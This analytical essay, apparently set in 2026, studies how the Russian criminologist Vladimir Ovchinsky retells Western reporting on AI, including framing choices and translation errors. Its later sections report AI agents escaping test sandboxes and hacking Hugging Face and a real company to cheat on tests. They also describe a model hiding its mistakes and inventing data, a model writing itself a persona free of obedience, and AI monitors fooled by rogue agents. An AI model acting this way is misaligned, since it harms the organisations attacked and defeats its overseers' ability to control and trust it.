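# Vladimir Ovchinsky's Russian digests of Western reports on AI

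## Who Ovchinsky is and which Western sources he uses

Vladimir Ovchinsky, born in Moscow in 1955, is a Russian criminologist and retired police major general who writes on crime, war and artificial intelligence. In 2026 most of his writing on AI has been digests, Russian articles that translate or summarize one or more foreign texts. The digests appear on the website of Zavtra ("Tomorrow"), a weekly newspaper that the nationalist writer Alexander Prokhanov founded in 1993. They often cover what an American newspaper printed about AI two or three days earlier.

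Seven AI articles that Ovchinsky published between June and October 2026 rest mainly on newspapers and magazines, and they take think tank research from press coverage. He nevertheless has a reputation for working from the reports of American think tanks such as RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). People also connect him with a well-known 2018 report on the criminal and military misuse of AI.

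### From the Interior Ministry to the newspaper page

Ovchinsky graduated with honours from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976. He then spent ten years in the Moscow region police and six at the ministry's research institute. He holds Russia's higher doctorate in law. From 1995 to 1997 he was an assistant to the interior minister, and from 1997 to 1999 he headed Interpol's Russian bureau, through which Russian police exchange information with forces abroad. That post is probably the closest to his present occupation, since much of the work is handling foreign material.

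Ovchinsky then wrote for the newspaper Moskovskiye Novosti from 1999 to 2001, spent a year as vice-president of the aluminium company SUAL, and advised the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court from 2004 to 2011. He has also advised the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the military alliance that Russia leads. He belongs to the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy, a Moscow association of foreign-policy specialists, and to the Izborsky Club, a circle of nationalist and conservative intellectuals that Prokhanov helped to found. His work appears on Zavtra's website, and his membership of the club also places him close to Zavtra's political line.

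None of these posts was in computing, but Ovchinsky claims a long acquaintance with the subject. On 6 September 2026, the news site Life.ru reported remarks he had made to the conservative outlet Tsargrad, in an article titled *«Американцам и китайцам не снилось»* ("Americans and Chinese never dreamed of it"). He said that the Soviet scientist Pobisk Kuznetsov had designed a "system of mathematical management of society" that could have run the country's economy and military. According to Ovchinsky, he already knew the words "artificial intelligence" at the time, the work was far ahead of anything in America or China, and fear of a hostile Western reaction stopped the project in 1988. He has called himself a student of Kuznetsov's. Life.ru offered no support for the story beyond his word, so it is better evidence of his outlook than of Soviet computing. He sees AI as a field in which his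 country once led and then gave way out of deference to the West.

### Newspapers and magazines

Four of the seven articles use The New York Times as a source. The earliest, Ovchinsky's *Революция ИИ* (2026) ("The AI revolution"), appeared on 31 July and retells a survey of the worldwide boom in data centres by four of the newspaper's reporters. *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* (2026) ("How Xi Jinping plans to conquer the future"), from 26 September, is based on Vivian Wang's report from Beijing and Shenzhen about China's state-led AI programme. *ИИ с думой о будущем* (2026) ("AI with the future in mind"), from a month later, draws on an essay by Linda Kinstler about how technology executives have taken over the work of predicting the future.

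In *ИИ стал умнее людей?* ("Has AI become smarter than people?"), dated 9 September 2026, Ovchinsky chose to combine the remaining New York Times piece with a Washington Post story, both dated 3 September. He opened with the Post story, in which Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters that its new Astra model met the company's definition of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than people. Ovchinsky then asked how OpenAI would control such a system, and answered with the Times account of how the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. This is the only case among the seven in which he combined two articles from different outlets.

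Two more of his sources are magazines. *ИИ наделил Америку огромной новой властью* (2026) ("AI has given America enormous new power"), of 20 June, is a Russian version of a leading article from The Economist about the Trump administration's order that the AI company Anthropic block foreigners from its newest models. *ИИ и сознание* (2026) ("AI and consciousness"), of 4 October, relays an account from Popular Mechanics, the only popular-science title among these sources. It covers a theory that the writer Jeff Stibel had set out in the journal Frontiers in Neuroscience, that consciousness arose from an organism's need to keep itself alive and not from intelligence.

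Ovchinsky works quickly. His digest of the Economist leader appeared on Zavtra's site on the evening of the issue's date, and the longest delay, for the September pair, was six days. He covers a wide range of subjects for one author in five months, including computing power, export control, Chinese industrial policy, runaway agents and the philosophy of mind. He follows the Western news closely, and wrote about OpenAI's escaped agents when the American papers did.

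Four of the seven texts are on Ovchinsky's own blog, and three are under a Zavtra heading called "Translations". The heading doesn't reliably show how much of a text is his. For example, he reproduces the Economist leader at length on his personal blog but puts only its first three paragraphs in quotation marks.

### An international body

One article has an institution as its declared source, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial markets. *Передовой ИИ угрожает мировой финансовой системе* (2026) ("Frontier AI threatens the world financial system"), published on 2 September, reports a letter that the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, had sent to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 two days before. The letter warned of cyberattacks carried out with advanced AI.

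Ovchinsky probably did not work from the letter itself. His September article includes a reply that Anthropic posted on X about testing its models, and a closing sentence on when and why the G20 created the Board. Bailey would have had no reason to explain the Board's origins to the ministers who oversee it. News agencies add such details to their stories, so Ovchinsky most likely retold an agency report without naming it. If so, even the most official of the seven sources reached him through the press.

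Ovchinsky draws on institutions more heavily when he writes about war. *НАТО готовится бить по России* (2026) ("NATO is preparing to strike Russia"), from 14 November, names no newspaper. He compiled it from a NATO meeting with arms manufacturers in Brussels, a speech by the alliance's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and appearances by two senior NATO officers at a Berlin conference. But he also relies on newspapers for military subjects, as he does for AI. For *В США моделируют войну НАТО с Россией* (2026) ("The US is modelling a NATO war with Russia"), he used a column by David Ignatius of The Washington Post, who had watched members of Congress and former officials play out a Russian attack on Moldova. From the same column he took figures from a private analysis by the Washington consultancy TD International, which counted 63 incidents linked to Russia against European targets since March.

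### Think tanks at second hand

Research groups appear often in the seven AI articles because the journalists whom Ovchinsky retells rely on these groups for facts. None of the articles is based directly on a think-tank report.

The July article includes several pieces of research that reached Ovchinsky this way. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and that the number, which doubles roughly every nine months, will reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that American companies hold some 80 percent of the computing power available for AI. The market-research firm IDC forecasts that worldwide investment in AI infrastructure will exceed $1 trillion in 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025. Ovchinsky put these passages in italics, as he usually does with what matters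 most, so the borrowed research is important to the piece. He also got "Europe 2031", an essay that imagines Europe as a vassal of American AI, from the Economist leader.

The most telling example is Ovchinsky's September article on the Hugging Face break-in, which relied on the newspaper. A digest of think-tank work would start from primary documents such as the 91-page report on the break-in by METR, a non-profit that investigates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and OpenAI's own 38-page technical account. METR published its report in late August, more than a week before Ovchinsky's article came out, so he had time to use it.

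By relying on the New York Times article instead of METR's 91-page report, Ovchinsky lost detail but gained the reporters' account of how METR did its work. They found that OpenAI set the terms, confined the inquiry to the single week of the attack on Hugging Face, and let the investigators read the agents' logs only in its own offices. They also quoted METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, as saying that the AI models the team used to get through the logs were "very gullible" and often accepted the rogue agents' own justifications. Russian readers therefore got METR's findings together with reasons for caution about them. However, Ovchinsky could select only from what the newspaper had already chosen to report.

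RAND appears once, in a historical reference unrelated to its current work on AI. In the October article, Kinstler recalls that the mathematician Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at RAND in the 1950s to help the US Air Force prepare for possible thermonuclear war.

People also associate Ovchinsky with older reports. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018 under the names of institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, CNAS, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and OpenAI, and a criminologist would have had obvious reasons to retell it. However, brief searches have found no Ovchinsky digest of it or of any RAND report, and whether he has digested CNAS or CSIS reports remains an open question. These searches are weak evidence that no such digests exist, particularly because he has been publishing since the 1990s and his older articles may survive only in archives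 or in print. Still, no known text supports the claim that he digests these institutes' reports on AI.

### How far the count can be trusted

The seven articles draw on eight Western texts: four from The New York Times and one each from The Washington Post, The Economist, Popular Mechanics and the Financial Stability Board. Three of the articles also end with a comment that Ovchinsky attributes to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model and his only non-Western source.

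The sample is small and not random. It covers seven articles from five months of a long career, and those months were unusually full of AI news, which would tilt any author towards the daily press. It also omits at least two AI pieces that Zavtra's site lists beside his articles and that are apparently also his. One, of 9 August, is about sixteen viruses that an AI designed from scratch, and the other, of 16 October, is about what a group of AI agents said to each other. Either could be based on a scientific paper or an institute's report. If both are, including them would change the proportions noticeably. The New York Times would still be the most frequent source, but think tanks might no longer be absent.

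### Asterisks and Russian legal labels

Ovchinsky puts asterisks after certain names, generally at the first mention. Russian publications use them to point to a note on an organisation's legal status. In the October article, The New York Times has one asterisk, Meta two, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York three. In the September article on OpenAI, both American newspapers have one and Meta again has two. In the NATO war-game article, The Washington Post and the Daily Telegraph have one each. The Economist also has one. The number of asterisks seems to identify the note rather than the seriousness of the offence, with one note apparently covering the Western press and another covering Meta.

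A Moscow court banned Meta's activities as extremist in March 2022, and Russian law requires the media to say so when they mention a banned organisation. The single asterisk is harder to interpret, since its position alone is not enough to tell which status, if any, the newspapers have. The Carnegie Corporation is a grant-making foundation. Readers may confuse it with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which is a separate organisation and a think tank.

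The label that would matter most for think tanks is "undesirable organisation". A 2015 law lets Russian prosecutors ban a foreign organisation that they consider a threat to the state's constitutional order, defence or security. The ban closes the organisation's offices in Russia and forbids the distribution of its materials, including through the media. People who take part in its work risk fines and, for repeated offences, prison. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has been banned since 2019. The rule on materials is a hazard for Ovchinsky, who regularly retells foreign reports, because a prosecutor could treat a long digest as distribution.

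Ovchinsky's articles do not support the idea that he relies on newspapers because a press article about an institute's findings is safer to translate than the institute's own report. RAND has no asterisk in the October piece, and neither METR nor Epoch AI has one in the others, so a legal label can hardly have kept him from their reports. Asterisks do not seem to deter him either, since The New York Times has one every time and remains his favourite source. Evidence of an effect would have to come from timing, such as a run of digests from one institute that stopped when prosecutors listed it. Habit and speed explain the present pattern just as well, since a newspaper story is short, topical and already written for the general reader.

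## How he turns a Western text into a Russian article

Ovchinsky follows much the same routine in each digest. He picks a recent text, gives it a Russian title and subtitle, usually names a source and its date, and retells the text at length. He sets some passages in italics or bold and sometimes adds a comment at the end. Media scholars call such choices framing, and each one can change what the text means to its new readers, even where he translates every sentence correctly.

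*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorts threats into digital, physical and political ones, then makes recommendations to governments and researchers. A digest of it would be the best test, because it would show whether Ovchinsky passed on the recommendations as fully as the threats. No such digest is known, nor is one of a RAND, CNAS or CSIS report, so the closest comparisons available are two articles from September 2026.

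### From the choice of text to the closing comment

The choice of text probably matters most, since a journalist has usually decided what to leave out before Ovchinsky starts.

His titles are mostly flat statements. Only one of the seven AI titles, from 9 September, is a question, "Has AI become smarter than people?", and its subtitle ("but are people ready for this?") makes sense only if the answer is yes. For the 2 September article, he split an English headline in two, making "Frontier AI threatens the world financial system" the title and moving the attribution to the Financial Stability Board into the subtitle. Zavtra's lists of related articles show titles without subtitles, so the threat appears there as plain fact.

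Ovchinsky names his sources late, if at all. In the article of 9 September, he retells three paragraphs before adding the stock line that The Washington Post "analyses the situation", with the date in brackets. He adds a similar line for The New York Times after four paragraphs. Neither line includes a headline or a reporter's name. In the article of 2 September, he names no newspaper.

This makes it hard to tell his words from the newspaper's. The second half of the 9 September article comes from The New York Times, but Russian readers learn this only after reading that the incident at OpenAI exposed wider worries about AI safety, and that the company's reaction casts doubt on the industry's willingness to be open. The judgement is the newspaper's, but with Ovchinsky's name at the top and no quotation marks, it reads as his.

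Zavtra's headings don't reliably show which articles are translations, and in September they were almost reversed. The 2 September article is on Ovchinsky's blog, although all but the closing comment is translated. Zavtra put the 9 September article under "Translations", but Ovchinsky joined its two halves himself and apparently wrote the bold subheading between them.

The question in that subheading is how OpenAI will control "its AGI", or artificial general intelligence. A few paragraphs earlier, readers learned that people in the industry disagree about whether AGI exists and whether the idea is useful, but the subheading presents the matter as settled. It also turns the Times story about a July incident into an answer to a question about Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September.

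Ovchinsky's italics can have a similar effect. One sentence begins "In Brockman's opinion" in ordinary type, then switches to italics for the claim that Astra meets the definition of AGI. A reader who skims the italics sees the claim but not that it is Brockman's opinion. But Ovchinsky also italicises less alarming passages, such as one about the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed law that would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

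### Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20

The press report behind the article of 2 September is a CNN story, Cooban's *Advanced AI threatens the world's financial system, watchdog says* (2026). Before its closing comment, Ovchinsky's article has nine paragraphs, which match nine of CNN's ten in the same order and with the same quotations. He may have worked from the English or from someone else's Russian translation. His readers had no way of knowing that they were reading a CNN story. CNN reserves all rights in it, but the footer of Zavtra's site places everything there under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit to the author, so anyone who reused the article under that licence would credit Ovchinsky.

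The original letter shows what got lost. Bailey sent it on 28 August, according to Vasques (2026) in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, and it became public on 31 August. Fitzgerald (2026) noted in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* that it is only two pages long.

Bailey dealt with markets first. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a summary for financial lawyers, he said the financial system had stayed resilient through the economic shock of war, then listed its weak points. Governments were issuing a lot of debt, and at shorter maturities. Private credit, which is lending outside the banks and the public bond market, was opaque and had many links to the rest of the system. Investors were also borrowing more to buy shares while a few highly valued companies dominated the market. He warned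 that one large shock, or a combination of shocks, could set off several of these problems at once.

Bailey turned to frontier AI, the most advanced models, only after that. His most immediate concern was cyberattacks. According to the Financial Stability Board's summary on the page for its *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), frontier AI "may" be able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and this "could" undermine confidence across the markets.

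Bailey also called on authorities to support the safe release and deployment of models, and on financial institutions to make sure that they and their most important suppliers could recover from an attack, according to the Financial Stability Board's press release (2026). According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms should get better at managing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, and be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing installed. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, quoted Bailey's request that firms prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

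CNN's reporter reversed the order. She began with AI, explained the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and covered the markets in a single paragraph near the end. She left out the advice. Ovchinsky then cut only one paragraph, which covered the G20 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, and the war between the US and Iran.

| Content | Bailey's letter | CNN | Ovchinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has stayed resilient | Yes | No | No |
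| Debt and high valuations of AI companies | Before AI | Near the end | Near the end |
| Buying shares with borrowed money | Yes | No | No |
| War in the Middle East | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks as the most immediate concern | After the markets | At the start | At the start |
| Countries without protocols for new models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice to authorities and firms | Yes | No | No |
| Comment by DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |

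By cutting the paragraph, Ovchinsky also removed the war, and Bailey had treated the war and the energy prices it drove up as part of the danger to markets. Ovchinsky may have cut the paragraph simply because it was out of date, since the meeting took place on 31 August and 1 September and his article went up at 02:20 on 2 September.

Most of the changes in wording are small, and they don't consistently soften or strengthen the original. In Russian, CNN's "ballooning" debt becomes "growing" and "stretched" valuations become "inflated". The "fake identities" that an Anthropic model used in a test become fake accounts.

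A more important change is in how the Russian article describes cyberattacks. CNN's reporter wrote of the potential for AI models "to conduct cyberattacks", which Ovchinsky's article renders as the potential for cyberattacks "with the use of" such models. A model that could itself be the attacker becomes a tool that someone uses. The sentence now describes ordinary crime with better equipment and no longer allows for loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. The article does include that idea in a later paragraph, which describes models that "got out of control" in testing, a fair translation of CNN's "went rogue".

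### What DeepSeek adds

The comment at the end is headed "Комментарий китайского ИИ DeepSeek" ("Comment by the Chinese AI DeepSeek"). It has five numbered points, each with an italic heading, followed by a conclusion, and is about as long as the news story. Ovchinsky doesn't give the question he asked the model or say whether he edited the answer.

The first four points mostly add emphasis. DeepSeek calls the Board's warning more than a scare story, picks out the lack of protocols as Bailey's main thesis, and predicts that rivalry between states will make it hard to coordinate rules. Its comment is also more alarming than Bailey's letter. Bailey wrote that AI valuations were stretched and that the system had so far held up, whereas DeepSeek describes a "bubble" in AI shares and a financial system that is already overheated. DeepSeek also suggests that AI could set off a chain reaction in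 weak markets. This happens to be close to Bailey's warning in the letter about several vulnerabilities at once, which CNN had left out.

DeepSeek's fifth point is that the statement contains no concrete scenarios and no hint of a solution. The first criticism is partly fair, because DeepSeek's examples of what is missing are methods of attack, such as manipulating markets with fake news, whereas Bailey's scenario of many firms failing together describes consequences. The second is wrong about the letter, in which Bailey proposed remedies for both authorities and firms. DeepSeek was almost certainly commenting on the text of the article, which had left out the remedies.

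So CNN's cut for length became, two steps later, a criticism of Bailey. Russian readers were told that the head of the Financial Stability Board had warned of a danger without proposing a response. DeepSeek then filled the gap with the conclusion that it is time for international safety standards for AI in finance, and Ovchinsky put this conclusion in bold. He could have caught the mistake by reading the Board's press release, which was on its website two days before his article appeared.

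### METR's report by way of The New York Times

The article of 9 September has a longer chain of sources behind it, starting with Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their inquiry to one week, which ran from 7 to 13 July according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

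The three investigators wanted to understand how the agents behaved and reasoned, but the Times reporters were at least as interested in the investigation itself. They described the terms OpenAI had set, the late nights in its offices and the investigators' doubts about their own AI tools. They also interviewed people who had no part in the report, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and the congressman Suhas Subramanyam. Ovchinsky's version presents METR's findings about the agents only after all of this, so it is mainly an article about whether anyone can oversee OpenAI.

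The change of subject also affects how much readers will trust the report. Wijk and colleagues called their investigation "brief" in its title, but stated at the front that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Ovchinsky repeated the Times's description of the report as the fullest account so far, along with its warning that the report might still not be the whole story. But in the passages on OpenAI's terms, he gives the restrictions and leaves out the investigators' assurance about redactions.

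Ovchinsky's contribution was to put the Post story first. English reports differ in how strongly they state the claim that AGI has arrived. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman presents it as a personal belief and says, "I think it might be about this model." Ovchinsky used the Post's firmer version, but he kept Brockman's "I think" and the invitation to readers to make up their own minds.

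He also retold Brockman's remark that the US government had tested Astra and asked for no changes. In his Russian version, the government tested it under a White House system that "ensures the safety" of new AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which reports the same Post story, describes the system as voluntary and notes that it expressly disclaims any power to approve models in advance. Zavtra's readers could easily take the remark for official clearance.

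### Odd wordings

Several phrases in the 9 September article are strange in Russian, and some are wrong. In the worst, which Ovchinsky put in italics, the OpenAI incident is becoming a "stumbling block" (камень преткновения) for the regulation of AI. This contradicts the passage it introduces, where, two paragraphs later, Subramanyam describes the incident as a possible catalyst for new laws. The English was probably something like "flash point".

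The same sentence has Anthropic and Meta reporting "smaller malicious programs", although Martin describes evaluations in which advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. The error probably comes from the word "rogue", which American reporters used throughout the affair. A rogue agent is one that has escaped its developers' control, whatever its intentions. The article also has "malicious agents", and where Wijk explains that AI tools fell for the agents' arguments, it attributes those arguments to злоумышленники, a word from crime reporting for people who intend harm.

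Both September articles therefore shift the emphasis somewhat from loss of control towards crime. This might reflect Ovchinsky's habits as a criminologist, but a few words in two articles are weak evidence, and both articles also keep the plain phrase "got out of control".

Other slips are less serious. Astra is described as "designed to work with computers practically as with people", but the English must have meant that it uses computers much as people do. Greenblatt's joking name for the inquiry, probably a pun on "slop", the slang for careless AI output, becomes an "investigation of dirty nonsense". One sentence about the two months before the attack on Hugging Face omits OpenAI as the subject, so the agents seem unaware of their own actions.

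The phrase for the closed environment that held the agents, виртуальной изоляторе, mistakenly joins a feminine adjective to a masculine noun meaning an isolation ward or a detention cell. The most likely explanation is that the sentence first had a feminine noun, perhaps песочница ("sandbox", the usual technical term), and that someone replaced it without correcting the adjective. That would mean that a person, either Ovchinsky or an editor, revised the text in a hurry. It is unclear from the mistakes whether a person or a program wrote the first draft.

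### Does selection distort?

Ovchinsky's method is most open to criticism in his treatment of the letter. The two-page document contains a diagnosis and a list of remedies, but his readers got only the diagnosis, along with a complaint that there were no remedies. The title also states as fact what the Board's summary says frontier AI "may" do.

However, most of this happened before the text reached Ovchinsky. CNN's headline already had "threatens", and its reporter had already removed the advice. Ovchinsky kept remedies when his source included them, and he kept replies from the companies under criticism, though someone trying to mislead by selection would have cut these passages first. His 9 September article includes Subramanyam's call for mandatory incident reporting, two bills before Congress, and an OpenAI spokeswoman's statement that the cooperation with METR set an important precedent.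 His 2 September article includes Anthropic's explanation that its models had been tested under deliberately permissive conditions.

Retelling at length is a fair defence of how Ovchinsky treats an article, but not of how he treats the document behind it, which he never saw and so can't preserve. His readers get roughly what an American newspaper reader gets, plus translation errors. He adds his own views mainly through the subtitle, the bold line and the italics.

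The defence also depends on attribution. One article cited The New York Times of 3 September, so a reader who doubted the "stumbling block" could find the right word there. The other gave no sign that it had taken the contents of Bailey's letter from CNN, so a reader who wondered whether Bailey had really proposed nothing would have had to find the letter itself.

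## How Western AI-risk ideas reach Russian readers, and his part in it

Western writing on AI risk reaches Russian readers by several routes. Ovchinsky's digests are among the faster ones, giving readers of a nationalist newspaper long retellings of American reporting within days. Two scholars in the field have cited a book he co-wrote. However, no Western idea about AI risk is known to have entered Russian debate through him, and most of the ideas in his digests also arrived by other routes, some of them earlier.

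### Translations and news summaries

Ovchinsky's work, which he does alone, overlaps heavily with that of InoSMI, a state-owned website that professionally translates foreign articles into Russian. On 14 October 2026, InoSMI published *ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("AI is getting out of control"), a translation of an open letter signed by 415 scientists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The scientists wrote that the recent escapes of AI models could be seen as proof that developers must learn to align models' goals, or as irresponsible breaches of ordinary security practice. They called for more work on both problems and, in the short term, for strict isolation of models with hacking abilities, including physical disconnection from the internet.

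InoSMI wrote the alarming headline itself; the scientists had called their text an open letter on AI and cybersecurity. But the translation includes the scientists' remedies as well as the danger, whereas Ovchinsky's article on Andrew Bailey's letter left the remedies out.

The business press usually offers summaries. On 5 December, RBC (РБК), one of Russia's main business news companies, published *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026) ("The Economist has warned of the risk of wars that people will not have time to stop"). The story is about military systems that make decisions faster than people can assess the consequences, so a clash between two armies using AI could escalate out of control. RBC named The Economist in its headline, whereas Ovchinsky's title for his June digest of the same magazine gave no source.

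The idea of AI as a hacker also reached business readers early. On 23 June, BFM.ru's *Ведущие разведки мира считают, что ИИ скоро станет слишком опасным* (2026) ("The world's leading intelligence services think AI will soon become too dangerous") relayed a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that models able to break easily into large companies and governments might be only months away. Ovchinsky's first known article on the Hugging Face break-in came a month later.

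The biggest stories reach Russian readers without a specialist's help. Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that AI companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Two days later the Agency of Political News published *Сотрудники ведущих разработчиков ИИ заявили о его опасности* (2026) ("Employees of leading AI developers have spoken of its danger"), with links to the state news agency TASS and the technology site 3DNews. The article also quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who said that the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. At Zavtra, Ovchinsky's own newspaper, another writer, Alexei Ivanov, covered the resignation in *ИИ «может убить всех нас к концу десятилетия»* (2026) ("AI 'could kill us all by the end of the decade'").

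### Institutes, scholars and soldiers

The Expert Institute for Social Research, a Moscow think tank close to the Kremlin, has done work closer to the kind associated with Ovchinsky. In November 2023 it produced *Искусственный интеллект (ИИ): политики для будущего* ("Artificial intelligence: policies for the future"), a set of slides timed for a large AI conference in Moscow. One slide ranks twenty think tanks by their number of AI publications in the first half of that year. Brookings leads with 18 of the 58 publications, and RAND has three. CNAS and CSIS are not on the list.

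Even this monitoring was probably second-hand. The institute's sources include two reading lists of think-tank writing on AI, from March and June 2023, compiled by the European Parliament's research service. If the count came from those lists, that would explain why so many of the twenty institutes are European.

The slides also briefly cover the central worry about alignment, which is that there is no guarantee superintelligent systems will share people's values, and that humanity could lose control of its future if these systems improve themselves beyond the abilities of the human brain. Russian officials could read this almost three years before Ovchinsky's 2026 digests.

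Scholars read the original Western reports. Evgeny Pashentsev of the Diplomatic Academy in Moscow studies how people might misuse AI to manipulate public opinion and unsettle societies, a field he calls psychological security. He coordinated *Злонамеренное использование ИИ и вызовы информационно-психологической безопасности в странах БРИКС* (2024) ("Malicious use of AI and challenges to psychological security in the BRICS countries"), a 148-page report published in Russian, English and Chinese. In its introduction, he cites the 2018 report directly as one of the first attempts to classify malicious uses of AI.

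Pashentsev also retells Western experiments. In one, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reversed a drug-discovery model to look for poisons, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 toxic substances. He suggests that someone could reverse other systems in the same way to find effective means of damaging public consciousness. He thus uses a Western result to make his own argument, which Ovchinsky rarely does in his digests.

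Other specialists have their own channels. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) studied Russian and Chinese debates about AI in war in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, using mainly military journals from 2014 to 2024 for the Russian side. They note that Western military thought strongly influenced Russian theorists in the 2000s, when the theorists were developing their ideas of network-centric war and information superiority. Readers with a technical interest can find *Обзор катастрофических рисков ИИ* ("An overview of catastrophic AI risks"), a Russian translation of a long survey by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

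### How the digests compare

Another example is Ovchinsky's article of 20 September 2026, *«Передовые» модели ИИ вновь накуролесили* ("'Frontier' AI models have been up to mischief again"), which combines a New York Times story of 16 September with a Washington Post story of 18 September.

| Route and example | Delay | Length | Attribution | Added opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovchinsky, September 2026 | Two and four days | Two long retellings | Newspaper and date | Title, italics and a footnote |
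| InoSMI, October 2026 | Two weeks at most | Translation of the letter | Signatories by name | New headline |
| RBC, December 2026 | Probably days | News summary | Magazine named in the headline | Little |
| Expert Institute, November 2023 | From a few weeks to over two years | A line or two per idea | Numbered list of sources | Conclusions about Russia's prospects |
| Pashentsev, June 2024 | Years | A sentence or paragraph per source | Author and year | His own theory and politics |

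Ovchinsky publishes sooner than the scholars and in more detail than the business press. InoSMI, his closest competitor, shows more clearly whose words readers are reading. His attribution varies a good deal. He credited both newspapers in September but named no press source in *Наступила новая эра опасности ИИ* ("A new era of AI danger has begun"), published on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in.

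He puts a single asterisk after the names of American newspapers. In the September footnote, it leads to the words "вражьи сми" ("enemy media") and a link to another page on Zavtra's site, although it looks like a legal label. Readers therefore get an almost unaltered American account of American companies' failures, marked as coming from a hostile source. Some may trust the account less because of the label, while others may find it especially convincing as an enemy's admission.

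### The ideas he carries

The articles of 23 July and 20 September bring the known sample of Ovchinsky's AI digests from June to October 2026 to nine. Cyberattack and loss of control are the most prominent risks in the sample and usually appear together. According to the July article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test because they guessed the company had the answers. The article compares their escape to an engineered virus leaking from a laboratory into the building next door.

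The September article has a similar story about Google. The testing company Irregular had asked Gemini models to hack an invented company, but the models reached the internet and broke into a real one with the same name. Google said it had not disclosed the break-ins because the models did no harm and stopped whenever they identified a target as real.

The same article comes closest to discussing technical alignment. It defines misalignment as a gap between an AI system's goals or actions and people's intentions and values, and describes six cases that OpenAI had disclosed. In one, a model called GPT-5.6 Sol wrote hidden notes reminding itself to conceal mistakes from users and, in some notes, to invent missing data. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself a persona with no duty to obey companies or governments. The article also reports OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved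 alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for long.

Russian readers learn much less about why any of this happens. Ovchinsky's digests seldom explain how training can reward a model for hiding an error, how researchers test for deception, or what they can learn by examining a model's internal workings. One exception is his article of 9 September, where the investigators' doubts about their own AI tools raise the question of whether AI can supervise AI. The gap comes largely from the newspapers, which report incidents but seldom explain methods.

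The digest about consciousness, *ИИ и сознание*, could mislead readers on this point. Its subtitle is a question about whether fear of a "revolt of the machines" is justified, and Jeff Stibel's theory suggests that greater intelligence alone will not make a machine conscious. That is little comfort if the danger is misalignment, because a model that hides its errors or breaks into a company is misaligned by the definition Ovchinsky had printed two weeks earlier, whether or not it is conscious.

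The digests also return to the power of AI companies. In the 9 September article, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that a shop faces more safety bureaucracy for selling him a hot sandwich than OpenAI does for running thousands of agents. In *ИИ с думой о будущем*, Linda Kinstler draws on the philosopher Jonathan White, who calls an open future a "democratic resource" and warns against leaving it to Silicon Valley.

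The two themes can conflict. The article of 20 September presents Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to pause AI development as a way to gain time for safeguards, and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Kinstler lists Amodei's call for a slowdown among the predictions that technology executives use to claim special knowledge of the future. A regular reader of Ovchinsky would come across both views within six weeks.

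Ovchinsky's digests present the rivalry between the United States and China partly as a contest between political systems. *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* describes a city government giving AI companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, and Ovchinsky italicises Xi Jinping's claim that China's strength lies in choosing a direction and sticking to it. The July article ends by reporting that American models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, so the company used a Chinese model. Ovchinsky italicises that too. The emphasis suits Zavtra's politics, although the fact came from Hugging Face.

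### Evidence that anyone has used his work

The clearest evidence of Ovchinsky's influence predates his 2026 digests. *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (Bazarkina and Pashentsev, 2019) cites *Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime*, a 2018 book by Ovchinsky and Elena Larina, for one idea, "synthetic information products" that are built from modules, as malicious software is, but aimed at people. Some modules would drive large numbers of people into depression, and others would then prompt them to perform particular actions.

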